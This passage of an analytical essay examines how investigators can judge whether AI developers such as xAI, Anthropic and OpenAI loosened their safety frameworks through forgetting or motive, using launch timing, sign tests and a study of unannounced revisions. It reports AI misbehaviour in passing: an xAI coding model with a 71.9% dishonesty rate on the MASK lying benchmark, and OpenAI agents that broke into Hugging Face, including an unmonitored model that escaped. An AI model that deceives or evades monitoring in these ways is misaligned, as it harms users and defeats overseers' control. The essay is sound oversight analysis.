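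The best reply to Lovely would have been that Anthropic dropped the promise in March and had explained why, which was true and already in writing. The spokesperson did refer Lovely to the company's published version history, but the reported reply begins with October 2024. Such a reply is slightly more likely if the company preferred not to draw attention to the March change than if its press office hadn't read the change log, but the difference is too small to choose between the two explanations.

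## Timing relative to product needs

If a safety rule goes unused for a year and a looser reading of it appears the week before a launch, the timing may well be suspicious. How suspicious it is depends on what else had happened by then and on when the company normally reads its rules.

### Five dates

An investigator should establish five dates, each of which is easy to get wrong: when the drafters wrote the provision, when they left, when the test results arrived, when the looser reading first appeared, and when the product shipped.

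Archived copies and file histories are safer evidence of when a document changed than its printed date, which may not reflect later edits. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a safety summary for the company's leading model at the time, is dated August 20, 2025. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the watchdog AI Lab Watch, xAI removed a reference to testing by the UK AI Security Institute on August 21 or 22 without changing the printed date.

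Drafters often move to another team long before they leave the company. After the move, colleagues can still ask them what a clause means but may not think to, so both dates are worth recording. Test results also lack a single clear date, because staff have usually tested earlier versions of a model and have some idea of its score before the official figure arrives. The useful date is the day they first had reason to expect trouble.

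A looser reading of a rule tends to become public in the safety report that accompanies a product, as OpenAI's disputed reading for GPT-5.3-Codex did. Outsiders will therefore nearly always first see it at release, even if staff settled on it a year earlier, and they would need internal records to learn when that happened.

The planned launch date matters more than the actual one. If staff adopted a reading of a rule three days before the planned launch, and the launch then slipped by three months, the published dates would make a rushed decision look unhurried.

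### What the order implies

A rule might forbid releasing any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, and the company might read it as covering only the version it sells, not a stronger version that its own engineers use. If someone wrote this reading down before anyone had tested either version, the staff didn't yet know whether they would need it. That is strong evidence that they didn't adopt it to rescue a particular product.

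A reading first recorded after the results suggests a motive, but less strongly than an early reading suggests sincerity, because many honest people don't think about a rule until they have a result to apply it to. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff who read a rule sincerely record their reading before the results 50% of the time, and that staff with a motive do so 10% of the time. An early date then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 5 (50 ÷ 10), while a late date multiplies the odds of a motive by only 1.8 (90 ÷ 50).

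A looser reading adopted early can still be motivated. It saves effort on average, and a company that dislikes strict rules can prefer it before seeing any scores.

The drafters' departure matters mainly because it lowers the chance that anyone remembers what a clause was for. If the looser reading appears while the drafters are still on staff, forgetting is a poor explanation. If it appears soon after they leave, the staff may have lost the clause's meaning, or may have waited until nobody was left to object. In that case the dates fit both explanations equally well, and the investigator has to check the records to see whether anyone raised the reading earlier and met resistance.

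Sometimes a company writes a safety rule after seeing its models' test results. It can then set the limit just above its best model's score, so the rule constrains nothing until a later model exceeds that limit.

### Counting readings near a launch

Several readings together can seem much more telling than one. Suppose a company launches four products a year, and an investigator treats the four weeks before each launch as a pre-release window. The windows cover about 30% of all days. The investigator finds six looser readings over the years, and five of them fall inside a window. If launches had no influence on when the company adopted its readings, each would have a 30% chance of landing in a window, and the chance that at least five of the six did so would be:

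6 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7 + 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.011

That is about 1%, which looks damning.

The trouble is that this calculation compares the company with one that reads its rules on random days, and no company does that. A rule about releases has nothing to say about most working days. People study it when a model is nearly ready and somebody has to decide whether it may go out. If 80% of all readings, strict and loose alike, happen inside the windows, the same sum gives a very different answer:

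6 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2 + 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.66

We should now expect a cluster like this about two times in three, not one time in a hundred as it first seemed. It shows only that the company interprets its rules when they constrain what it can do.

I think this objection is correct, so an investigator should compare the looser readings with stricter readings made equally close to release. Suppose the same company also adopted six stricter readings. If five of those also fell inside the windows, the timing of the loose ones is not evidence that launches go with looseness. If only one did, then six of the twelve readings fell inside the windows, and five of those six were loose. Shuffling the loose and strict readings at random among the twelve dates would produce a split at least that lopsided in 37 of 924 arrangements, or 4%. That is less striking than 1%, but this comparison tests whether readings made near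 launches are more often loose.

The count is also easy to distort. Three readings from the same meeting are closer to one event than to three. An investigator who tries windows of two, four and six weeks and reports the most striking result will find patterns that aren't there, so investigators have to fix the window before they look at the dates. The comparison should include a stricter reading only if it disadvantaged the company, so it should leave out readings that require only safeguards already in place.

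In August 2026, OpenAI interpreted its safety rules strictly even though this worked against its product needs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI expanded its testing, slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it could have waited for firmer evidence. It confirmed the finding on September 1 and warned that the new safeguards might wrongly flag and stop legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A list of OpenAI's looser readings near launches should also include this stricter one.

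The days before a launch still matter. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But the pressure he describes is greatest when a finished model is waiting to be released, which is also when honest staff have the most reason to consult the rules.

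### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, dated August 20, 2025, set a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as its criterion for deploying a model. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

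Eight days later, on August 28, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI releases agentic coding model aimed at high speed* (2025). The model had been available under the codename "sonic" since the week before. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated August 26, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the model.

People don't forget a rule in eight days. Even if half of all safety rules lost their meaning within a year, at a steady rate, only about 1.5% would lose it within eight days. But some people may not have heard of a very new rule. The coding model's card never mentions the framework, though it follows the method of the Grok 4 card, which refers to the framework near the top. The staff who wrote the later card may not have known about the framework, but they would have had to be somewhat inattentive to miss it.

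xAI wrote that the model was for coding, that it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general assistant, and that the results therefore "do not currently pose serious concerns". That is a judgment about risk. xAI did not acknowledge the threshold or explain why it could release a model that exceeded it. Gallagher summarises the defence as a claim that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model, but outsiders inferred that exemption from xAI's statement.

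The reconstruction has some support in the text. In the closing section of its framework, xAI said the benefits of a particular "type of release" might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. Its example, giving a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted defenders, is quite different from a general release of a coding tool, but the wording is broad. xAI also ran MASK without the software that lets the model work as a coding agent, so the score may reveal little about how it behaves in that role.

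AI Lab Watch points out, however, that the threshold has no condition about a model's purpose. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with a model that acts on its own. xAI also undercut its own explanation by writing in the same model card that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general chat model, and giving that as the reason for running the tests at all.

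The date xAI learned the score is missing, and it would help a good deal here. If xAI knew the score before August 20, it published a limit that a model about to be released would break. Someone trying to evade the rule is unlikely to have written it that way, since a few words exempting coding models would have avoided the problem. An early score would suggest that the drafters had only general assistants in mind, or that they weren't talking to the people who tested the coding model. If the score arrived between August 20 and August 26, the company found its explanation within six days, when it already had a bad result and a launch was approaching. That order fits a motivated or knowing reading better.

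xAI certainly knew one score when it adopted the limit. Grok 4 had a rate of 43%, and the company published that figure under the same date as the framework. Grok 2, an older model, had lied on 63% of the questions, according to AI Lab Watch. So the limit fell between an old model that would have failed and a current one that passed. A company might choose such a number because it marks real progress or because it is painless, and choosing it doesn't tell us which.

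xAI also had an easy way to try to comply. It had found that telling Grok 4 to be honest, in the instructions it places before every conversation, sharply reduced deception. A company that knew it was about to break a week-old public rule might at least have tried the same with the coding model. Perhaps xAI did, and the rate stayed high. But publishing the 71.9% rate with a brief excuse looks more like xAI did not feel bound by the limit than like it was hiding a breach.

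Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, takes a harsher view. In The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, he says that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". "Quietly" is partly fair, because readers had to compare two documents to notice, but xAI published both.

xAI's later conduct gives little support to the idea that coding models were exempt. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December 30, repeated the limit in the same words. Critics had been complaining for months by then, so if xAI had always meant to exempt coding models, it had good reason to say so. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the two versions of Grok 4.1, a general-purpose model, scored 49% and 46%. Both scores are just under the limit, which we would expect if xAI took it seriously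 for general assistants, but this could also be chance. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30, no longer includes the numerical limit.

So the timing makes loss of understanding very unlikely, but it does little to distinguish between the other explanations. Of these, a sincere but convenient belief that the rule was about chatbots seems to me slightly more likely than the others.

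### Anthropic's change before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's case from May 2025 is simpler in one way, because staff had just rewritten the standard and so could not have forgotten it. On May 14, the company issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with the altered footnote that widened the exception for insiders in its ASL-3 security standard. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on May 22. The dates are relevant to whether Anthropic loosened the requirement because it was badly drafted or because the company could not meet it in time.

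Anthropic's general explanation for its revisions is that it always meant the policy to be "a living document", updated as it learned more about risks and safeguards. That fits the May change reasonably well. Opus 4 was the first model it released under ASL-3, so its security staff were probably checking their work against every line of the standard for the first time. Such checking exposes commitments that go further than anyone had thought through, and stopping a skilled insider who already has access to the systems is among the hardest problems in security. People find the faults in a rule when they come to use it, which is also why simply counting readings near a launch did not work.

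The timing of the previous revision makes the innocent account a little harder to accept. Anthropic had issued version 2.1 on March 31, six weeks earlier, while the other gaps between its first five versions ran from five and a half months to thirteen. If the company had long thought the insider clause was mistaken, it could conveniently have fixed it then, so whatever prompted the change probably arose, or became urgent, between the end of March and the middle of May. The timing suggests that preparations for Opus 4 prompted the change, but we can't tell from it whether they revealed a drafting mistake or a safeguard that would not be ready.

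Two dates from inside the company could separate these explanations: when somebody first objected to the insider clause, and when staff concluded that Opus 4 might need the ASL-3 protections. A complaint from a security engineer in 2024, before anyone knew which model would need ASL-3, would be good evidence that the clause was faulty. If the first objection came a few days after staff reached their conclusion about Opus 4, the need to ship is a much better explanation. It would also help to know whether the old wording would have delayed the launch, since a company that could already meet the stricter text had little to gain from changing it.

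Anthropic has since promised, in version 3.0, to avoid making the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". That promise doesn't apply to the 2025 footnote, which came earlier, but the same standard suits this case. Version 3.0 compares well on timing. When Anthropic gave up the commitment to pause, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, stopping while careless rivals carried on, had "not yet arisen". Dropping a promise before it binds gives critics more time to argue about it than changing it eight days before a launch.

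### OpenAI's reorganisation and the rewrite of its framework

At OpenAI, in the summer of 2026, the events came so close together that people could read almost any story into their order.

Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, wrote on July 11 that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. That month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On August 17, journalists including Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The day after these articles appeared, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework.

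OpenAI denies the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story, and concedes that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own. In both accounts, senior staff run separate areas of risk, and apparently nobody lost a job. The accounts differ on whether there is still a team overseeing those areas. The Financial Times also reports that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, which would be a commercial motive for the reorganisation but not obviously for loosening any rule.

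In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for changing its framework, the Hugging Face incident and evidence that Astra might be Critical. It described these as separate developments, and had already said that Astra took no part in the break-in. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release, which journalists called a "rewrite". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the existing text dates from December 2023. Constantin also reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

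The dates fit a suspicious reading, in which the company removed the people who guarded its rules and then set about changing them, but they also fit several more ordinary explanations. The Hugging Face incident could have caused both the reorganisation and the rule changes, since a bad failure is a common reason for either. If managers had planned the reorganisation before the incident, it can't have been a response, so the date of the plan matters more than the date it took effect. Coincidence is also plausible. A company that reorganises twice a year at random times has about a one-in-six chance of having done so in the month before any given announcement.

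The timing of the rewrite is even easier to explain. OpenAI had already promised to issue an update before any model reached Critical, and it announced one eleven days after saying that Astra might be at that level and two weeks before deciding that it was. An update was due around then whether or not anyone had changed the preparedness team.

A reorganisation can cause a company to lose its understanding of a rule. When one team is split by subject, each new owner may know one part of the framework well, and nobody may remember why the parts fit together. But drafters who move to other teams can still answer questions, so their knowledge is lost only if they leave or their colleagues stop asking. The decision on Astra is some evidence that the knowledge survived. About a week after the reported disbanding, OpenAI acted on the Critical cybersecurity threshold before it was sure that the model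 had crossed it. People who no longer understood the provision would have been unlikely to apply it so cautiously. However, the company was also under intense scrutiny after Hugging Face, so its strict reading in August may not predict how it would read the provision under less scrutiny.

There is also no looser reading to explain, because the measures that OpenAI announced with the rewrite were mostly stricter than before. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold, and extended its monitoring to more of its training, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. If a new text later weakens a provision, the order of events in July and August will become relevant, and the investigator will want to know who drafted the change. If members of the old preparedness team wrote it, or saw it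 and agreed, the reorganisation probably had little to do with it. If their successors wrote it without consulting them, the investigator would need to check whether the provision had recently delayed a product.

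## Whether ambiguities are resolved in the company's favour

Any company will sometimes take the cheaper reading of an unclear clause. It becomes suspicious when the company does so nearly every time. The argument behind that suspicion has three steps:

1. People who have forgotten what a clause meant have to guess, and their guesses should come out too strict about as often as too loose.
2. This company's mistakes nearly all come out too loose.
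3. So something other than forgetting is causing them.

### Nine out of ten

A sign test shows how surprising such a lopsided record would be. It ignores the size of each mistake and counts only its direction. Suppose an investigator finds ten clauses that a company has misread, nine of them too loosely. If both directions were equally likely each time, there would be 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten mistakes. Ten of those contain exactly nine loose ones and one contains ten, so the chance of nine or more is:

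(10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 11 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.011

That is about 1%, so chance looks like a poor explanation.

The sign test counts only mistakes, so the investigator needs to know what the drafters meant in each case. A looser reading that matches their intention isn't a mistake. If four of the nine looser readings turn out to be faithful clarifications, six mistakes remain, five of them loose. If mistakes were equally likely to be loose or strict, at least five out of six would be loose 11% of the time.

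### Does forgetting have a direction?

The weak step is the claim that forgetting produces errors in both directions. Safety rules mostly tell people to do something they would otherwise skip. Staff who forget the reason for a rule lose a motive to follow it and notice only the trouble it causes. A new manager who doesn't know why "independent reviewers" had to come from outside will probably ask the team down the corridor. It is hard to imagine the same ignorance leading the manager to hire two outside firms.

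Editing can have the same effect. Someone who shortens a rule without knowing its history cuts the details, which are often what the rule requires people to do.

Forgetting can also make a rule stricter. Staff may forget that a clause had an exception, or keep running a test years after the danger it was meant to catch has gone. But there is no reason to expect an even split. If 80% of honest losses run loose, the chance of nine or more out of ten is:

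10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

A result that looked like a one-in-a-hundred coincidence is now quite ordinary, and the likelihood ratio changes just as much. Suppose a company with a motive reads ambiguous rules loosely 95% of the time. It would then read at least nine out of ten loosely in 91% of cases. That result is about 85 times as likely under motivated reading as under honest forgetting if honest forgetting produces loose and strict readings equally often, but only 2.4 times as likely if honest forgetting produces loose readings 80% of the time.

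Outsiders are also more likely to hear about mistakes that favour a company than about mistakes that don't. If a company runs an unnecessary test, nobody complains, no journalist writes about it, and the company itself may not notice. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own compliance listed four shortfalls. The company had replaced the placeholder tasks, finished some tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin its policy mentioned. All four favoured the company, but a compliance review is meant to find shortfalls and would not normally list the times staff did more than the policy asked.

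Suppose outsiders learn of 80% of loose mistakes and only 20% of strict ones. If 80% of an honest company's mistakes are loose, about 94% of the ones that become public will be loose. If ten of its mistakes became public, there would be an 89% chance that at least nine were loose.

### Comparing expensive clauses with cheap ones

A better test is whether the company reads clauses loosely more often when the stricter reading would be more burdensome. Honest forgetting may favour loose readings in general, but it should affect easy and burdensome clauses about equally.

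The figures in this table are invented. They describe a company that has had to interpret twenty unclear clauses.

| | Read loosely | Read strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter reading would have been expensive | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter reading would have been cheap | 6 | 4 |

The company read sixteen of the twenty clauses loosely, which an even split would match or exceed only 0.6% of the time. But a company that had read eight clauses loosely in each row would get the same result from a sign test, and its record would suggest general laxity more than self-interest. In the table, all four strict readings concern cheap clauses. If cost had made no difference, and the four strict readings had fallen at random among the twenty clauses, the chance of that would be:

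(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 0.043

This is weaker evidence than the sign test seemed to offer, but it is more specific to motivated reinterpretation, because a general tendency to read rules loosely can't produce it.

One objection is that cost is a clue to what a clause means. Drafters seldom intend a ruinous requirement, so the more a stricter reading would cost, the more likely they meant something milder. A company that interprets its rules faithfully could therefore produce the same table. The solution is to include only clauses where drafting notes or other records show that the drafters meant the stricter reading, though this may leave too few clauses to count.

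The investigator should also ask someone who doesn't know how the company read the clauses to sort them into those that put a heavy burden on the company and those that put a light one. That person should work from estimates made before each decision, because once a company has committed itself to a launch date, almost anything that would delay the launch looks like a heavy burden.

A clear pattern of ambiguities resolved in the company's favour would suggest that convenience shaped the readings, but it wouldn't show whether the staff knew what they were doing. It would still be strong evidence against genuine forgetting, because people usually check a demanding requirement more carefully than an easy one and so should misread it less often.

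### A material that nobody could make

Organisations sometimes forget things they badly want to remember. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in the W76, a US Navy nuclear warhead. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989, and the government later shut the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, set out to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it needed Fogbank again and had great difficulty making it.

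The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that NNSA had spent $69 million addressing the production problems. The first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008. GAO concluded that the agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank, since it had documented little of the process in the 1980s and nearly all the experts had since gone.

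NNSA had nothing to gain from forgetting how to make the material, because it wanted the material and lost money and time as a result. Forgetting is much more likely to be genuine when it harms the people who forget. Most looser readings of safety rules don't offer this reassurance, because they immediately save the company effort.

In questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. It said it had closed the plant and had to build up production from nothing, and that retirements made this harder. An agency in charge of nuclear warheads has an obvious reason to prefer this account. The Center also resisted the idea that expertise had been lost, and argued that the audit showed terrible management. That is partly right, since GAO found that NNSA had a plan for dealing with the risk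 but didn't carry it out effectively.

The loss was also useful to some people. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* says they had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. So an investigator should ask who gains from the *claim* that an organisation forgot something, as well as who gains from the forgetting.

The original makers never had some of the missing knowledge. After engineers restarted production, the new material still had problems, which they traced to an impurity. The warhead material depended on this impurity, but the original makers had never documented or controlled it, and the modern process removed more of it than the old one had. Safety rules can have the same gap if a clause worked for a reason that its drafters never noticed and so could not have passed on.

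Fogbank also shows that an investigator has to consider who gained or lost from the forgetting, and when. Keeping few records presumably saved effort in the 1980s, while the $69 million expense fell on other people more than a decade later. An investigator who looked only at that expense would miss the earlier benefit.

NNSA discovered its loss because the material didn't work. A company that reads a safety rule too loosely gets no such warning, because the product ships on time and nobody complains. A reading that is too strict causes delays, so somebody asks whether the rule really requires this and checks the drafting notes. Suppose staff forget what the rules meant and make 100 honest mistakes, half in each direction, then later correct 40 of the strict ones and 10 of the loose ones. Of the 50 that remain, 40 are loose. The original mistakes were evenly split, so the imbalance comes entirely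 from which ones people checked.

Selective checking could also produce the pattern in the invented table, because staff check expensive strict readings the most. Each employee may be sincere, but if they double-check only the unwelcome readings, the company as a whole is engaging in motivated forgetting. An investigator can detect this by comparing the company's first readings with the ones it kept and seeing which first readings staff went back to verify.

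### Counting changes to the text

Outsiders can't run the cost comparison on real companies because interpretations leave so little public trace. Amendments do leave one, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted them. Because the study covers only changes to the rules' text, it can't show whether companies interpret unclear clauses in their own favour. It does show in which direction the rules have changed and how much of that change companies announced.

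Zhu tried to collect every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and retrieved all but three known documents. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, recording whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each one, or moved it to another document. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is a material weakening. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

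Companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. The share is 70% if the 54 mixed cases are excluded.

The 306 changes aren't independent, because one decision to simplify a document can loosen twenty commitments at once, so a sign test on 230 out of 306 would give a misleadingly small probability. It is safer to count revisions. Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of the twelve revisions, and if both directions were equally likely, nine or more would occur about 7% of the time. Zhu also says no theory predicts that companies will loosen and tighten their rules equally often.

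The 75% also leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If each counted as a strengthening, the share of changes that loosened something would fall to 48%. That count would be too generous, because a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a dropped promise to stop training, and 57 of the additions come from a single revision by Meta. Still, because of these additions, the study can't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall. It is much better evidence that companies tend to loosen existing promises when they revise them.

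### How much the companies announced

For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of what had changed, such as a change log or a blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. They would have learned this for 140 of the 392 material changes, additions included. For another 134, the account mentioned the general area but not the direction or substance of the change. It didn't mention the remaining 118 at all. So 64% of the changes were silent revisions if the vague mentions count as silent, and 30% if they don't.

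By the strict standard, companies did not announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures are nearly the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies were about equally likely to not mention a weakening or a strengthening at all, but they were vaguer about the weakenings.

Much of the strict gap comes from Google DeepMind. In the two revisions Zhu traced, the company clearly announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings. The other companies together were silent about 65% of their weakenings and 59% of their strengthenings. Silence was more common for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions, but sometimes by only two percentage points, and several revisions contain only a few strengthenings.

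xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Yet it loosened 65% of the commitments it changed, against 78% for the other companies, so the least communicative developer wasn't the one whose changes ran most heavily towards weaker rules.

The coding deserves some caution. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assisted with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Three fresh runs of the model disagreed with some of the results, so Zhu re-examined 249 entries and had new instances of Claude recode them blind. This lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate evidently depends a lot on how the coder understands "mentioned".

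Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less on whether the company had announced it. On that question they scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. No human coded the material independently of Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. Leaving Anthropic out lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%, which is some evidence against Claude being lenient towards its own maker.

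Someone who counts sentences will also find more silent changes than someone who counts whole sections. Zhu, for example, treats Anthropic's October 2024 replacement of its bold sentence about pausing as a silent weakening, although version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training in some circumstances. When Zhu grouped the changes by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient one to 20%.

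### Provisions that two companies loosened

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare the wording before and after.

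In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts, or government agencies, unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to a statement that it "may" do so.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it "will" update its safety cases, the arguments that a model is acceptably safe. In version 3.0, it wrote that it "may" update them if monitoring after release shows a need. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". For AI that speeds up AI research, the threshold in version 2.0 was progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 dropped the "2x" and replaced the dates with "historical rates". Google DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its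 definitions, but a doubling is easier to check than a substantial acceleration.

Most of these edits replace something specific with something general. We would expect such edits from a company that wants more discretion, but also from an editor who wants a shorter document and doesn't know why it listed three councils. The change from "will" to "may" is harder to explain as tidying, because it saves no space and most professional drafters know the difference.

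Stelling and colleagues looked for changes that lowered a company's score, so their tables of changes contain only weakenings. Zhu traced the same two revisions in full and found that xAI weakened 17 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 7, while Google DeepMind weakened 17, strengthened 7 and added 8. A sign test applied to the tables alone would therefore test how the researchers chose their examples.

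Stelling and colleagues don't accuse either company of bad faith. A company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes, and some of the original commitments may have been poorly judged. They say that without change logs that give reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening.

### What silence is worth

A company that doesn't realise it has weakened a rule will usually say nothing about the change, as will one that realises and hopes nobody notices. If the unaware company stays silent 95% of the time and the secretive one 90%, because it sometimes covers itself with a vague phrase, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Silence can count against the company having been careful and open, but it can't show whether the company was unaware or secretive.

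Zhu's figures for strengthenings give a rough idea of how many changes go unannounced through carelessness. Companies failed to announce clearly 52% of the changes that made their rules stricter, and they had little reason to hide those. If they were equally careless about weakenings, about 97 of the 187 weakenings would have gone unannounced, but 130 did. The other 33 or so need another explanation, which could still be innocent. Zhu points out that the people who write change logs may be keen on the new measures they have introduced.

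In OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for example, Zhu counts 30 weakened commitments, 2 strengthened and 10 added. Ten of these 42 changes appear nowhere in the company's account. One of the ten is a footnote about models that OpenAI derives from an existing model by training it further (fine-tuning), compressing it, or teaching a second model to imitate it. Under the footnote, a derived model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures if the original is below the High threshold. The footnote is not among the twelve items in the change log, and in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI refers to "stronger requirements".

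Despite the omission, the change became public within about a day, when Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes him as writing, "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments." He was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework, which made his complaint more credible.

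OpenAI had a plausible reason for the footnote. It wrote in the same framework that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up, and testing every small variant would be a heavy burden. The footnote was also convenient for the company for that reason. Whoever drafted it knew about it, so ignorance could explain only why it was left out of the log, if the person who compiled the log thought it was a technicality.

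The log did cover the fiercely criticised clause on adjusting safeguards when a rival is less careful. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". A company that wanted to hide its least popular changes would probably have left that clause out first. On the public evidence, the company seems more likely to have overlooked the footnote or judged it minor than to have concealed it.

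Earlier drafts of the change log could overturn that conclusion. If one of them listed the footnote and somebody deleted the entry, the omission was deliberate. OpenAI's behaviour after Adler's complaint is more informative than its earlier silence. It replaced the published file in June 2025, and Zhu found only typographical corrections and the removal of a duplicated passage. OpenAI could have added the missing entry then but didn't, though few companies amend old change logs.

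A redline makes most of this guesswork unnecessary. Zhu examined Anthropic's redlined revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the markup showed all five material changes, while the company's prose summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Anthropic published no redline for the much larger rewrite that produced version 3.0, and its account of that rewrite omits 27 of the 86 material changes. SB 53 requires a justification for material changes but not a list of them. By the strict standard, 60% of changes were silent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. There are too few revisions to judge the law's effect, but these figures show no sign of improvement.

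### When a company chooses the stricter reading

A fair count has to include cases where a developer read its rules against its own interest, as OpenAI did when it treated Astra as Critical. The best-known earlier case is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It wanted to implement the protections before they became necessary, and kept the option of removing them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

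The safeguards had drawbacks. Filters check conversations in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which takes extra computing power and sometimes blocks legitimate questions. Anthropic also listed more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models, so that a thief would struggle to copy one unnoticed.

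It isn't obvious that Anthropic chose the stricter reading here. By its own summary, its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a threshold, and for any model the company had "not yet determined" to be "sufficiently far below" one. If Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was close to the threshold, the text seems to have required ASL-3, and the company was following its rule. Anthropic still had to judge what "sufficiently far below" meant and whether the test results showed it. It had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and staff determined to avoid the new safeguards could have tried to clear Opus 4 too. That would have been harder. The company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had told Time that Opus 4 did better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, as Obsolete reported.

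The company had also already borne much of the cost. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had begun implementing the standard in anticipation of future models, although Sonnet 3.7 didn't need it. The cost comparison should therefore count only what the stricter reading would still have cost on the day of the decision. Applying safeguards that are nearly finished is much cheaper than holding back a model for a year while engineers build them. Still, a company that prepares for a strict reading before it has to is behaving quite differently from one that hopes to avoid it.

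Any tally of how Anthropic resolves ambiguities also has to consider the activation together with the weaker insider clause the company had adopted eight days earlier. Anthropic was strict about whether the safeguards applied but lenient about part of what they had to achieve. These may have been two sensible decisions, but they would also fit a company that reads its rules strictly only when the burden is manageable.

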